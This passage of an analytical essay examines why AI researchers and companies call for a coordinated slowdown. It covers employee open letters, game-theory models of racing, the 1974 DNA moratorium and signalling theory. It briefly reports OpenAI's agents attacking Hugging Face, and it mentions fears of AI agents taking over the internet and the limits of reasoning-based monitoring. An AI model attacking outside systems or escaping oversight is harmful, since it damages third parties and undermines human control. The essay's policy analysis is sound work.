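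Some people signed only on condition of anonymity. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July lists 867 signers by name and 267, nearly a quarter, anonymously, with only their employers shown. A worried employee at Meta can learn from such an entry that somebody else there agrees, but not whom to talk to. Readers also have to rely on the organisers' checks, which they cannot repeat without the names. There is a little evidence that the organisers knew who was behind at least one alias. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to list him as roon.

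John Schulman, who signed to help create common knowledge, also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate by themselves. Common knowledge can help with this, because a researcher who wants to draft an inspection scheme with a rival company needs some assurance that people there would be willing to discuss it. After 28 July, she could point out that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had both signed the letter. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that so much agreement was striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries".

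How much of this was news depends on the company. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) notes that Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work, so its leaders' worry was already public. Meta's 62 signers were probably more of a surprise. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that making superintelligence broadly available was the safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

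### What a missing signature means

Andrew Trask roughly estimated that the share of staff who signed ranged from about 10% at Anthropic to 2% at Google DeepMind. Across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he counted 1,095 signers among 26,259 employees, or about 4%.

The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask's staff total of 10,219 must cover only part of Google, since Axios reported that its parent company employed nearly 200,000 people. But the signers listed under Google include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. So probably fewer than 2% of DeepMind's staff signed, and about 0.1% of the parent company's staff did.

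The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Some may never have seen the letter, and others may have feared for their jobs, wanted a stronger text, or thought their company's endorsement was enough. In the group of ten that stalled, nine people said nothing, but each would have spoken if enough others had gone first, from two for the least cautious to nine for the most cautious.

Neither Sam Altman nor Demis Hassabis was among the prominent names at the top of the list of signatories. But according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter. Metz and Ghaffary wrote that both men had recently called for an international watchdog for the most advanced models. Mowshowitz thought Elon Musk's company, xAI, was the only conspicuous absence among the major developers. That could mean its staff are less worried, or that nobody sent them the letter.

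Differences between companies can also arise by chance. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half would end up with one rioter or none, because they lacked someone with a threshold of 0 or 1. Two research teams with the same range of opinions could differ just as much in how many people speak up.

### The cost of speaking

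Some employees faced a contractual risk if they spoke out. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as the New York Post (2024) reported. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the group's complaint that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements, or promises not to criticise the company. The signatories asked AI companies to give up such agreements where the criticism concerned risk.

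Under Granovetter's model, these agreements can silence more people than they bind. If a contract silences the person with threshold 0, the other nine stay silent too, even if they have signed nothing. Someone who resigns over safety probably has a low threshold for speaking about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, said he left OpenAI because he had "lost hope" that it would act responsibly.

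The letter's signers could show their colleagues that others were worried, and explain why those colleagues had heard so little about it, without giving away any secrets. Platformer warned readers not to expect startling revelations, and Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The lack of revelations is a fair criticism of the letter as whistleblowing.

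Two years later, with over a thousand people on the July list, employees were still voicing some worries only anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees who knew about the models also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

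Hardly any of this was in the July letter, and it is much riskier to say. An employee who says her own executives care too much about profit is accusing her employer, rather than agreeing with it as she would be, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, if she asked for government tools to pace the whole industry. Anthropic's alignment lead did write publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by his chief executive.

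The sources may have had other reasons to stay anonymous, since describing an unreleased model may breach a duty of confidentiality however the company views safety complaints. Two dozen sources are also a small share of the roughly 16,000 people at the two companies, and they may not be typical. The companies gave Mills a different account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". But if the sources are right about how many colleagues share their fears, those colleagues are in much the same position as the engineer before the letter, because they can read that the fear is widespread but not who has it.

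### Where the mechanism breaks

A letter can only make common knowledge of what it says. The July organisers chose words that people with quite different views could accept. The statement asks only for tools, uses "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and does not spell out the worst dangers. Mowshowitz admired how skilfully the organisers had worded it, and thought it came as close as possible to the best trade-off between what a letter says and who will sign it.

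Because of that trade-off, signers still don't know how far their colleagues would go. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He could not tell from the list alone how many other signers felt the same urgency and how many only thought a contingency plan was sensible. The list could even create false common knowledge, if people who want an immediate slowdown assume that a thousand colleagues want one too. A ballot with separate questions about building the tools, slowing down now and stopping altogether would make a less impressive headline, but signers would learn more about their colleagues' views.

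An employer's endorsement creates a different problem. When a chief executive has signed, an employee with no strong opinion risks little by signing and may do so to fit in, so colleagues learn less from her signature about what she thinks. This doubt applies most to Anthropic's signatures, because both the company and its chief executive backed the letter.

However, the pressure cannot have been very strong, since about nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not sign. The anonymous signatures are also evidence against strong pressure. An employee who wants to please her boss gains nothing by signing anonymously, so the 267 people who hid their names probably had some other reason to sign. Meta's signers had less protection than Anthropic's, so each of their signatures is more informative, though there were far fewer of them.

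A letter can also backfire by revealing how few people signed. Suppose a worried employee at Google DeepMind had guessed that half her colleagues agreed with her. If she sees that 2% signed, she may decide that she is nearly alone and say even less than before, though she would be misreading the number for the reasons given above. The organisers put the number of signers at the top of their page, and an outsider divided it by the number of staff. Mowshowitz replied to the low percentages that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. That is true and probably reassured some readers, but a junior engineer wondering about her immediate colleagues would find little comfort in it.

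Collecting names in private gives organisers some protection against this, because they can quietly drop a letter that attracts too few. As a result, outsiders mostly see the letters that succeed. If a company's staff gave up on a letter after thirty signatures, their colleagues may never have heard of it, and anyone judging the industry's mood from published letters would overestimate how easily its employees agree.

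## Why people ask for a rule they do not follow alone

A chief executive may sincerely want AI development to slow down and still not slow his own company, because acting alone may achieve little. A fishing crew that wants the stock to recover can likewise want a quota and keep fishing, since staying in port does little good if other boats catch the fish it leaves behind. Telling people to start with themselves is fair when their own restraint helps regardless of what others do. For example, a man who complains about litter can make the street cleaner by not dropping any, even if his neighbours still do.

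Whether an AI company is more like the man or the crew depends on what happens when it holds back and a rival does not. Two simple games show how much difference this makes.

### Two games

Two companies each choose to restrain themselves or race. Each gets 4 points if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. A company that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, because it loses its customers and the rival builds the dangerous model anyway. The games differ only in what a company gets for racing while its rival restrains itself.

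| What the two companies do | Your payoff, first game | Your payoff, second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You restrain, rival races | 0 | 0 |
| You race, rival restrains | 3 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the rival shows restraint. In the first game, the expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Restraint is better when p is more than two-thirds. A company that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, although it would much prefer that both stopped. If its estimate rises to 70%, restraint becomes slightly better, at 2.8 to 2.7. Game theorists call a game with this structure an *assurance game*.

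In the second game, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p expected from restraint for any p. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

In both games, a company can race today and sincerely want a rule that stops everyone, because it prefers a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 2. Its failure to slow down on its own may still be a moral fault, but it is poor evidence that the company doesn't want the rule.

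An unenforced call for restraint can change behaviour directly in the first game if it makes companies more confident in one another. This effect is limited because a company that intends to race also gains when its rival restrains itself (3 points instead of 2), so it has a reason to sound cooperative. In the second game, confidence is never enough to make companies restrain themselves, so a call can help only by making enforcement more likely.

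Enforcement need not be perfect. If a racer in the second game has a one-in-four chance of being caught and losing 6 points, the average value of racing falls by 1.5 points, and restraint becomes the better choice once p is above one half. Weak enforcement therefore turns the second game into a version of the first, where trust matters. For restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the expected penalty must be more than 2 points.

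Quick detection can have a similar effect without any fine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI agreement between two states, which is worth 1 to each if they keep it. The first to cheat has about an even chance of winning the resulting race if the other side notices quickly, and a much better chance if it does not. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. If slow detection gives the cheat a 90% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, its expected value from cheating is 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26, which is more than the 1 it gets from keeping the agreement. If quick detection reduces that chance to 50%, the expected value falls to 0.7, and the state does better by keeping the agreement.

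Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a related game-theory paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (2026). In the paper, firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster, and firms with a lot of trust are unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. A public letter is probably most useful in this intermediate case, because the firms could settle on either outcome. Clark concluded that companies need to share information about their work and have ways of verifying it.

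### Why the parties disagree about the game

President Trump dismissed Dario Amodei's September proposal by saying "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Anyone who believes this will think that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, or much more. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. If racing makes that much more likely, coming first could easily be worth less than a joint slowdown. The two men could therefore agree on the game theory but disagree about what to do, because they value coming first differently.

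*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, makes such disagreements explicit by modelling a race between two players. The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, when coming first brings none, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* falls on both players and can exceed the value of a safe win. Otherwise, according to the preprint, losing control could never be worse than being dominated by the other player. The model also includes *technological uncertainty*, which leaves neither player sure of winning. If everyone knows what it takes to build superintelligence, that knowledge may encourage a confident front-runner to race.

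*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, gives the capability gap between the players as the fourth quantity and describes the four outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both players pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't, much as in the first game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

The preprint's subtitle rightly claims only that self-interest *could* drive countries towards a moratorium. Nobody has measured the winner's advantage or the harm from losing control, so the model can show which beliefs would make a pause rational but not whether those beliefs are true. The Future of Life Institute also organised the 2023 pause letter and would presumably welcome the conclusion, so the inputs deserve close scrutiny, though readers can check the logic regardless of who funded it.

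The New Indian Express called Amodei's essay "a Subversion document", because he assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to keep it behind. In the model, as the newspaper explains it, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. If so, sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing may do more for an agreement than further chip controls. In his sequel, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, but he still wants to keep the export controls.

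Two players can even agree about the danger and race because of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". A player's gain from leading the race instead of following is

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Here V is the value of the prize, I is the investment needed to win it, and D is the damage if the technology goes wrong. The two π terms are the player's estimates of the chance that the technology would be safe if the player won and if its rival won. When the estimates are equal, the last term is zero, because the player thinks a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. If the player gives itself a 90% chance of building the technology safely and its rival 80%, and puts the damage at 1,000, the last term adds 100 to the gain from leading. It would add 200 if the damage were twice as great. So a player that thinks it is safer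 than its rival has more reason to race when it expects a disaster to do more damage. Both rivals can easily think they are the safer one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for this trap. Amodei says his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He concedes that his approach works better for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". In thezvi's view, Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards both good practices and superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if even the best current practices are inadequate.

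The payoff of 0 for restraint against a racer is also open to dispute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies alone would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that payoff were 1, a country in the first game would need to be only 50% confident of its rival's restraint, instead of 67%. In the second game, a country would still do better to race.

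### What Amodei and Pachocki have proposed

These games help explain Amodei's three steps. The first, embedded evaluators, mostly provides detection. Amodei wants outside teams such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to have lasting access to each frontier company. The teams would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic could take this step alone because being watched is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

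In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They cannot safely do all of this by themselves, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and he has asked for an antitrust waiver. Asking the government for help is therefore more than a way of avoiding action. Critics see this request as sinister, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic and other incumbents would benefit at the expense of newcomers. The magazine also quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective method, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". One would expect this view from someone who thinks he is in the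 second game, or who expects at least one rival to behave as if they were in it.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, criticised the proposal as a plan to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

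Verification gets harder at each step. Amodei suggests the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But satellites could count missiles, as the newspaper points out, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't detect them from a distance. An AI agreement might similarly have to start with whatever the parties can observe.

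In *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay for OpenAI, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required. He also thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A concrete milestone would mark that point, such as a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

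The limits would rest partly on the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each piece of text, on average. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, predictions in that range would be about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation and not the proposed limit. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

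Even a sincere group of companies would have trouble agreeing on this measure. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 1.00 and 0.77 per token, and the second appears much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. But a rival would have to ask for the correction, and would then look like it was making excuses.

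Perplexity also misses large gains in capability. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred caps on computing power, partly because companies held below a capability limit would keep accumulating better methods.

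In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that frontier companies' published safety thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare what each company requires or tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. They warn that without common minimums, companies could race to the bottom.

Anthropic's statement in June was vaguer and, as reported, closer to an opinion about what would be desirable than to an offer a rival could accept. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reported that Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, thought the world would benefit if frontier development slowed or stopped for a while. Anthropic made its position conditional on others slowing too, and it had already withdrawn a commitment in its scaling policy to pause on its own.

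### The trouble with conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI suggested a slowdown, provided it was coordinated globally. The news site gentic.news called this condition "a masterful rhetorical move" that let both companies endorse the idea with no practical obligation.

The arithmetic supports this objection if every company must agree. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33%. With ten companies, it falls to 11%. If one company is certain to refuse, the chance is zero, and the others can make any promise on that condition without having to keep it.

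But a conditional pledge can make it easier for the rival to agree. Suppose a company binds itself to restrain if its rival restrains and to race if its rival races. The rival can then no longer race while the company restrains, and it no longer risks restraining alone and getting 0. It gets 4 if it restrains and 2 if it races, so it should restrain, even in the second game.

This depends on the pledge being binding. In the first game, a company whose rival restrains does best by restraining too, so it has good reason to keep its word. In the second game, it would gain a point by breaking its word, and the rival knows this. The pledge then needs a means of enforcement, such as a law that takes effect once enough companies have signed. It also needs fast detection, or a rival could race in secret for six months before anyone responded.

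A company can also choose an easier condition. Requiring agreement from four of the five companies, instead of all five, would raise the chance of meeting the condition from 33% to 74%. A company that insists on unanimity while one rival openly refuses should expect people to doubt it, unless it can explain why the last company matters so much. AI companies may have such an explanation, since a single careless developer could do great harm, but that makes it more important for them to say what they would do if only some companies agreed.

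The demand that companies simply slow down is strongest where their own caution helps regardless of what their rivals do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and tighter controls at OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack even if every other company had carried on at full speed. Some smaller steps also help regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI published its perplexity scores although, as Pachocki acknowledged, they let competitors see where it stands. A company can cite the games to justify not stopping alone, but not to justify skipping precautions whose burden it could bear whatever its rivals did.

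### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists made an unenforced call for restraint that other scientists followed. On 26 July 1974, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered genes could spread through *E. coli*, a bacterium used in the work that also lives in the human gut.

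The biologists asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. For a third type, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully. They also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee.

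Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter did not provide for inspections, so "universally" may mean only that nobody reported a breach. Still, compliance seems to have been remarkably good for a request with no legal force.

The biologists had several advantages over anyone asking for restraint in AI. They were following their own rule. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped develop the technique, and Berg had already paused some of his own experiments. Few laboratories were ready to do the work, and the letter mentions only "several groups" with plans. In a field that small, a scientist could know most of the people he had to trust, and some of the rivals most likely to beat him to a discovery had just promised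 to wait.

The wait was also short, since the meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975, about seven months after the letter. Most participants agreed that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, and they had some force because the agency funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold support. Even in 1974, biologists might have worried that ignoring the letter would put their next grant at risk.

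Finally, there was little money at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Before then, the main reward for a forbidden experiment was scientific credit, and a biologist had to publish the experiment to claim it. An AI company, by contrast, can secretly train a model and use it to write code or improve the next model.

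The biologists were therefore in the first game and had good reason to trust one another. The frontier AI companies have far more to gain from breaking a joint pause, and no single funder supports both the American companies and their Chinese rivals. The 2023 pause letter called for six months, slightly less than the biologists waited, so keeping a pause short is clearly not enough by itself to get companies to comply.

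Of the AI proposals, Pachocki's is the most like the 1974 letter, because he too wants work beyond a certain point to wait until researchers understand the danger better. But the biologists specified which experiments should wait and roughly when they would meet to reconsider, while Pachocki has not yet named a first limit or a date.

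## When a public statement is evidence of what the speaker believes

A company that plans to race benefits if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to call for caution whatever it believes. The rival, legislators, employees and newspaper readers all have to judge how much they can infer from the call about the company's beliefs. They can do this by estimating how often speakers who believe the risk from AI is grave would say or do the same thing, and how often speakers who don't believe this would. If both groups would do so equally often, the statement or action is not evidence of what the speaker believes.

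### A signature and a resignation

In an example with invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 AI researchers believe the risk is grave. A listener who knows nothing else about one of these researchers should put the chance that she is a believer at 50%. If 60% of the believers and 40% of the others then sign a letter calling for AI restraint, the signers are 300 believers and 200 others, so the listener's estimate for anyone who signed rises to 60%.

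Suppose too that 5% of the believers would resign in protest, as would 0.2% of the others. That is 25 believers and one other person, so the chance that someone who resigned is a believer is 25 in 26, or about 96%. Believers resign 25 times as often as the others but sign only one and a half times as often. Statisticians call each of these figures a *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that someone is a believer after seeing an act equal the odds before it multiplied by the act's likelihood ratio.

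| What the researcher does | Share of believers | Share of others | Chance that she is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Does not sign | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Resigns | 5% | 0.2% | about 96% |
| Does not resign | 95% | 99.8% | about 49% |

Critics often ask why researchers who fear AI keep building it. On these numbers, staying in the job lowers the estimated probability that a researcher believes the statement by only about one percentage point, because nearly all believers stay too. If half of the believers would leave, staying would lower it to 33%. The critics' objection is therefore strong only if they can show that many believers would quit.

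Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave a reason to doubt that. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ printed in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but trust nobody else to act responsibly, so they think they must get there first.

The 96% estimate depends heavily on only one non-believer resigning. People leave jobs because they are tired or have quarrelled with a manager, and some may then cite AI risk because it sounds nobler. If 1% of the non-believers did this, five of them would resign alongside the 25 believers, and the estimate would fall to 83%. The estimate also depends on the reader's starting point. With the original rates, a sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 14% after a signature and 74% after a resignation.

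### A thousand names on one letter

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did not decide independently. They read the same text and the same news about Hugging Face, many had the same employer, and some had probably heard from the same persuasive colleague. If they had decided independently, and every signature bore on the same question, such as whether people who work with the newest models generally find them alarming, the effects of the signatures could be multiplied together. If one signature multiplied the odds by 1.5, ten would then multiply them by about 58, and a thousand by a number with 177 digits.

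Suppose there is a 10% chance that a letter calling for AI restraint would collect a thousand names even if its signers were not alarmed, because their employers backed it and their friends had signed. Collecting that many names is then at most ten times as likely if the signers are alarmed as if they are not. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that they were alarmed should therefore raise that estimate to no more than about 91%. A longer list would justify a higher estimate only if signers who were not alarmed were less likely to produce it, for example because it included names from companies that opposed the letter.

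The other 999 names are even weaker evidence of what any particular signer believes. They make signing safer, which attracts people who would not have signed alone. Someone who signed early, without knowing whether others would join, therefore gave better evidence of her own view than someone who added her name to an already famous list.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which belief is in question. A signature on the pause letter was decent evidence of unease about AI companies. But it may have been little or no evidence of whether the signer feared extinction, since relatively few of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents saw AI as a looming threat to humanity.

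### Why the cost must differ

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a costly act can separate two groups that look alike. His example was an employer who cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Applicants can get an education, which in this model does not raise their productivity. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones a half, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

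The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant does better without the education if 2 − y* < 1, so y* must be more than 1. A more productive applicant does better with it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups. At 1.5 units, a more productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 1.25, while a less productive one who did the same would end up with only 0.5. Everyone would meet a requirement of 0.8 units, and nobody would meet one of 2.5.

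The same reasoning applies to a speaker who wants others to believe her. A signal separates sincere speakers from imitators if

cost to a sincere speaker < gain from convincing others < cost to an imitator

A large sacrifice alone does not show that a speaker believes a statement. If believers and non-believers would lose the same amount by making the statement and gain the same amount by convincing others, either everyone will make it or nobody will.

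Resigning should be easier for a believer than for an imitator, even though both lose the same salary. A believer may find it hard to keep working on something she thinks could kill everyone, and she may doubt that her shares will ever be much use to her, whereas an imitator gives up a job he likes. Spence also pointed out that people need not think of themselves as signalling. A researcher who resigns only for her own peace of mind still gives everyone who hears of it evidence of what she believes.

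Signalling can also be wasteful. When the two groups are equally large, Spence's employer would pay everyone 1.5 if nobody could signal. With signalling, even the productive applicants end up with less than that after paying for their education. AI companies could have a similar problem. If the public believes only researchers who resign, the companies will lose the staff who worry most, though the public might prefer those people to stay.

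### What costless words can convey

Most calls for restraint are cheap talk, meaning that they require no sacrifice from the speaker and are not binding. They can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker called Sally who knows her own ability but whose employer does not. If she would be bored in an easy job and miserable in one too hard for her, she has no reason to lie, so her employer can believe her. But if she wants the harder job whatever her ability, because it pays better, her employer learns nothing from what she says.

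Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can be believed only in broad terms. In effect, she reports the range in which the truth lies, and her message can be more informative when their interests are closer.

In a simple version of their model, the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener considers every value equally likely. A researcher knows the true value but wants the listener to believe it is 0.1 higher, perhaps because she would like more money for her field. If the listener took exact figures at face value, the researcher would always add 0.1. But suppose he listens only for "low", which he takes to mean 0.3 or less, and "high", which he takes to mean more than 0.3. He will then estimate the danger at 0.15 on average when she says "low" and 0.65 when she says "high".

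Suppose the speaker wants the listener to believe a number 0.1 above the true value, and he will believe 0.15 if she says "low" and 0.65 if she says "high". If the true value is 0.2, she wants him to believe 0.3. "Low" gets him closer to that, so she honestly says "low". If the true value is 0.4, she honestly says "high" for the same reason. With more than two words to choose from, she would sometimes have reason to mislead him. If she wanted to add 0.25 or more, she would have reason to do so even with two words.

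A vague statement can be easier to believe than a precise one. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 gave no probability, and a reader might reasonably believe that its signers thought the danger serious, yet distrust an exact figure from them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, talk conveys nothing useful when the speaker and listener have completely opposed interests, as in a zero-sum game. The interests of AI companies and the public are not completely opposed, because a disaster would hurt both.

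Public statements can also understate a speaker's fear. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. If he is right, a listener should assume they are more worried than they say publicly. But he is only one witness, and outsiders cannot check what he heard in private.

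A statement that commits the speaker to nothing is more convincing when it is awkward for them to make. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is harder to see what Anthropic or Hubinger gains from this admission than from general talk of dangerous AI, which might flatter a company that builds powerful systems.

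A cynic can ignore public statements without contradicting himself. Farrell and Rabin show that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the listener treats words as noise, so the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully. They find this absurd where people share a language and have no strong reason to lie. Real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

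### Paying now or paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can *tie their hands* by making a public threat or promise that will embarrass them at home if they back down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

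An AI company that promises to hold back runs a comparable risk. If a rival then races ahead, the company must either keep a promise that no longer makes sense to it or face the consequences of breaking it.

Quek (2020) added two more types in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by separating when the speaker bears a cost from whether that cost depends on what the speaker does later. The four types might look like this when applied to AI.

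| When the cost falls | The same whatever the speaker does later | Depends on what the speaker does later |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | *Sunk cost*: a researcher gives up shares | *Reducible cost*: a company deposits money and gets it back if it keeps its promise |
| Later | *Instalment cost*: a company houses outside evaluators year after year | *Tied hands*: a company publishes a deadline and loses trust if it misses it |

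Quek then tested the four types of cost in experiments. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. If this holds for AI companies, small sacrifices may persuade hardly anyone, and a company with a modest sum to commit would do better to put it in a refundable deposit. Quek also discusses a weakness of instalments, which is that the payer may stop paying. An AI company could do this by dismissing its evaluators.

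A public statement ties the speaker's hands only if an audience will punish the speaker for going back on it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that such punishment is fairly rare in international crises. It tends to occur when the public already wanted a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat, so it is difficult to tell whether people are angry that the leader broke their word or that the policy is softer than they wanted.

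AI companies' promises raise the same doubt. Whether Anthropic's next promise counts as a costly signal depends partly on what the company lost by withdrawing its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### What real acts cost

The acts in the table run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive for whoever performs them.

| Act | What it costs | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
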